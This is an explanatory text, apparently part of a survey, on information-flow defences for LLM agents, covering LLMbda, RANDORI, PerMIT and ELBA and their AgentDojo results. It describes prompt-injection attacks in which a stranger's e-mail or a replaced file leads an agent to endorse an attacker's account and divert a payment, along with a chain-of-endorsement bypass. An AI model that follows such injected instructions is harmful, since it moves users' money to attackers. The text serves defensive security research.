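LLMbda adds conversations with a model to the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions. Every value has a label, and every step of execution passes labels on. The conversation also has a label, the join of the labels of everything the program has sent. When the model replies with code, the interpreter runs it with the conversation's label as the program-counter label. Code the model writes after reading a stranger's e-mail is therefore untrusted from its first line.

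Two operations control what the model sees. `fork` runs a piece of code on a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original, and `clear` empties the conversation. To create a quarantined model, the program forks the conversation, clears the copy, and asks the model about the e-mail there. The answer comes back labeled untrusted, and the planner's own conversation is unchanged. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, but an LLMbda program can create one wherever one is needed.

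LLMbda also prevents leaks through branches not taken by stopping any run that tries to add to a public conversation from inside a secret branch. Suppose a program sends the model a message only if the clerk's secret salary is more than 4,500. If the interpreter allowed the message and raised the conversation's label to secret, a run without the message would still leave the conversation public, and readers could infer from the missing message that the clerk earns 4,500 or less.

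### Noninterference when a model samples its answers

A stopped run can still reveal that the clerk earns more than 4,500. The main theorem doesn't rule out this kind of leak because, like most noninterference theorems for programming languages, it doesn't cover whether a run finishes.

The theorem also has to account for randomness, because a language model samples its answers and two runs with identical data may end differently. Comparing individual runs would make almost every agent look insecure, so Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of the results instead.

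Take two starting states that look the same to an observer, and let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees result q from each. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem states that there are always numbers ω(q) such that

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and the sum of all ω(q) is at most 1.

The two sets of probabilities could become equal if the program finished more often. Suppose a model picks one of two greetings for the company's website with equal probability. If it picks "Good morning", the program enters a branch that stops the run when the clerk earns more than 4,500.

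| Result | Clerk earns 4,000 | Clerk earns 5,000 | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Good morning" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The run never finishes | 0 | 0.5 | – |

The values of ω add up to 1, so the program meets the condition. If the website always displayed "Hello" for one salary and "Good morning" for the other, ω would have to be 1 for each greeting, so the total would be 2 and the program would fail.

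Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but this definition turned out to be wrong. In the example, "Hello" appears in half of the finished runs for one salary and in all of them for the other, although the salary affects only whether a run finishes. They also prove that the leak, measured as half the sum of the differences between each result's probabilities for the two salaries, can't exceed the probability that a run never finishes, averaged over both salaries. Here, both numbers are 0.25. If a program always finishes, the limit is zero and an observer learns nothing.

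### Endorsing without releasing secrets

The theorem so far covers programs without endorsements. LLMbda's `endorse` operation takes a value with label ℓ and a target label t. With pc as the program-counter label again, the result has

integrity I(pc) ⊔ I(t) and confidentiality C(pc) ⊔ C(ℓ).

The program can choose the target's integrity, but the result is always at least as secret as the original value. Endorsing the salary file, for example, makes it trusted but keeps it secret.

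A second theorem, which Garby and colleagues call insulated noninterference, applies to an observer who may see all public data, trusted or not. The guarantee holds in full for this observer, whatever untrusted inputs an attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses. If the assistant endorses a stranger's e-mail, the stranger might divert a payment, but can't use the endorsement to get the salary file onto the website.

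This guarantee is possible partly because LLMbda has no operation for declassifying data. Swapping the two parts of the label would give a language that can declassify but not endorse, and the same proof would then show that integrity is protected. A language with both operations would need further conditions, such as those for nonmalleable information flow, because an endorsed choice could determine which secret the program releases.

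*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves an integrity guarantee for agents that store memories between conversations. The system hides untrusted memories from the planner until a person or a checking model confirms the exact value at a gate. Suppose two runs have the same user input and the same random choices, and differ only in their untrusted memories. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaves identically. This theorem has also been checked in Lean. An attacker can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays, but the person or model at the gate may still approve something harmful. Approvals also carry over to later tasks, so once the bookkeeper has confirmed an account number for the payment tool, the agent may use it with that tool again.

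### Code that tries to raise its own trust

In LLMbda, the integrity formula limits endorsements in code that a model writes. Suppose a stranger's e-mail persuades the model to write this line:

```
pay(endorse(stranger_account, trusted), 900)
```

The model has read the e-mail, so its conversation is untrusted, and the interpreter runs the line with an untrusted program-counter label. The endorsed account number therefore gets the integrity label untrusted ⊔ trusted, which is untrusted. If the payment tool requires a trusted account number, it rejects the call.

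If the planner writes the same line before reading any untrusted text, the program-counter label is trusted. The result's label is then trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted, so the payment goes through. An endorsement cannot make data more trusted than the code that performs it. Myers and colleagues' compiler rejects endorsements in an untrusted context, while LLMbda runs them with no effect on trust.

A chain of endorsements can get around this limit. If a program endorses the whole e-mail and then asks the model to write code based on it, both the conversation and the code are trusted. Any endorsements the stranger persuades the model to write into that code then take full effect.

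Garby and colleagues suggest adding a mark, E, to the integrity label of everything a program endorses. Instead of using `endorse` directly, the model has to call a function that stops the program if a value already carries E. In the example, the endorsed e-mail passes E to the conversation, then to the code written from it and to every value that code computes, so a second endorsement fails. The tools' policies have to accept E as trusted, or even the first endorsement would be useless. Garby and colleagues haven't proved exactly what this remedy guarantees.

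They also describe a function that endorses only values from a fixed list, such as the categories "invoice", "complaint" and "other". A choice from a list of n values carries at most log₂ n bits. The function endorses a copy of the value, checks the copy against the list, and returns it only if it matches. If it checked the list first, it would be branching on untrusted data, and an endorsement inside that branch would have no effect. Like other narrow answers, this works for categories but not for account numbers.

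### RANDORI's results on banking tasks

To test the language, Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI, after the Japanese word for free sparring in martial arts. The agent practices before it touches real data:

1. The planner writes a program for the user's request and runs it on invented account data. The tools change nothing, and every file contains the same placeholder text.
2. If the program fails, the planner reads the error and tries again.
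3. The planner writes a final version, which runs on the real account.

Errors from the real account could carry untrusted labels into the planner's conversation, and every program it wrote afterwards would be untrusted. If the planner tests its programs on invented data instead, the conversation stays trusted, so the endorsements in the final program take effect.

Garby and colleagues ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times without attacks. They also reran CaMeL with two of the three models.

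| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| RANDORI without endorsement | – | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | – | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | – | 37.5% |

RANDORI completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and nearly twice as many as CaMeL did with them on. This comparison somewhat overstates RANDORI's advantage, because its policies are looser than CaMeL's. The results are also imprecise because there were only 16 tasks. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 56 to 94 percent for RANDORI with GPT-5.2 and 11 to 64 percent for CaMeL with its policies. The effect of endorsement is easier to explain, because three of the tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents.

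Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attacker needs a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so writing the program in advance is enough to stop the attack. The other combinations test the labels better. They account for 423 runs, including both runs in which the attack succeeded.

### Why two attacks succeeded

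Both successes came from the same attack on the same task, with GPT-5.2. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a request for a different payment. The planner's program endorsed the payment details in the file, as the task required, and the payment tool accepted them.

The theorems don't rule out this attack. The insulated theorem protects secrets, but the attack changed a payment. Integrity is fully protected only in programs without endorsements, where even a model that an attacker completely controls can't get past the tools' checks. When a program endorses a file, it declares the file trustworthy, and labels can't distinguish an honest bill from a thief's. Refusing all payment details from files would stop the thief but also make the user's task impossible. The same kind of attack is outside the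 stated scope of CaMeL's defense.

The guarantees also depend on people labeling data sources correctly and putting checks in every sensitive tool. LLMbda treats all data sources as part of the program, and Garby and colleagues leave a better model of outside tools to future work.

### Reusing an established language

LLMbda needed a new interpreter and new proofs. Other researchers reuse languages that already have safety features. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to write programs in Scala. The system wraps private data so that the agent can transform it only with functions that have no side effects. The compiler accepts a function that summarizes a contract but rejects one that also sends the contract over the network. This approach assumes that the compiler and the library that supplies the tools are correct.

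*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, May 2026) introduced a similar approach. In its system, ELBA, the agent writes Haskell, a language whose types show which side effects a program may have. The compiler checks each program against the type the developer expects before any tool runs. The developer's surrounding code is also in Haskell, so the rules cover the loop that retries failed programs, which they don't in CaMeL.

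Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents, as long as the generated code passes the type checker. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the answer and runs it. The properties come from existing libraries. For information flow, ELBA uses LIO, a Haskell library that researchers had already proved sound. LIO keeps a current label that changes with everything the program reads, like a process's level in LOMAC. A program can confine the change by reading untrusted data in a separate computation and receiving the result in a labeled wrapper.

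An agent in ELBA can read a message and then call another agent, bound by the same rules or stricter ones, to decide what to do next, so it doesn't have to finish writing its program before seeing any data. On AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 with its policies on, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL. Without policies, ELBA completed 14 to 18. ELBA took about three times as long to run as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the model more often.

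The models resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on the Slack tasks even without policies, so those attacks couldn't test the policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worse case, in which any agent that read an injected instruction received it as its task. Without policies, up to 42 percent of these attacks succeeded. With policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, but the agents completed only 40 to 48 percent of the users' tasks, compared with 67 to 76 percent without them.
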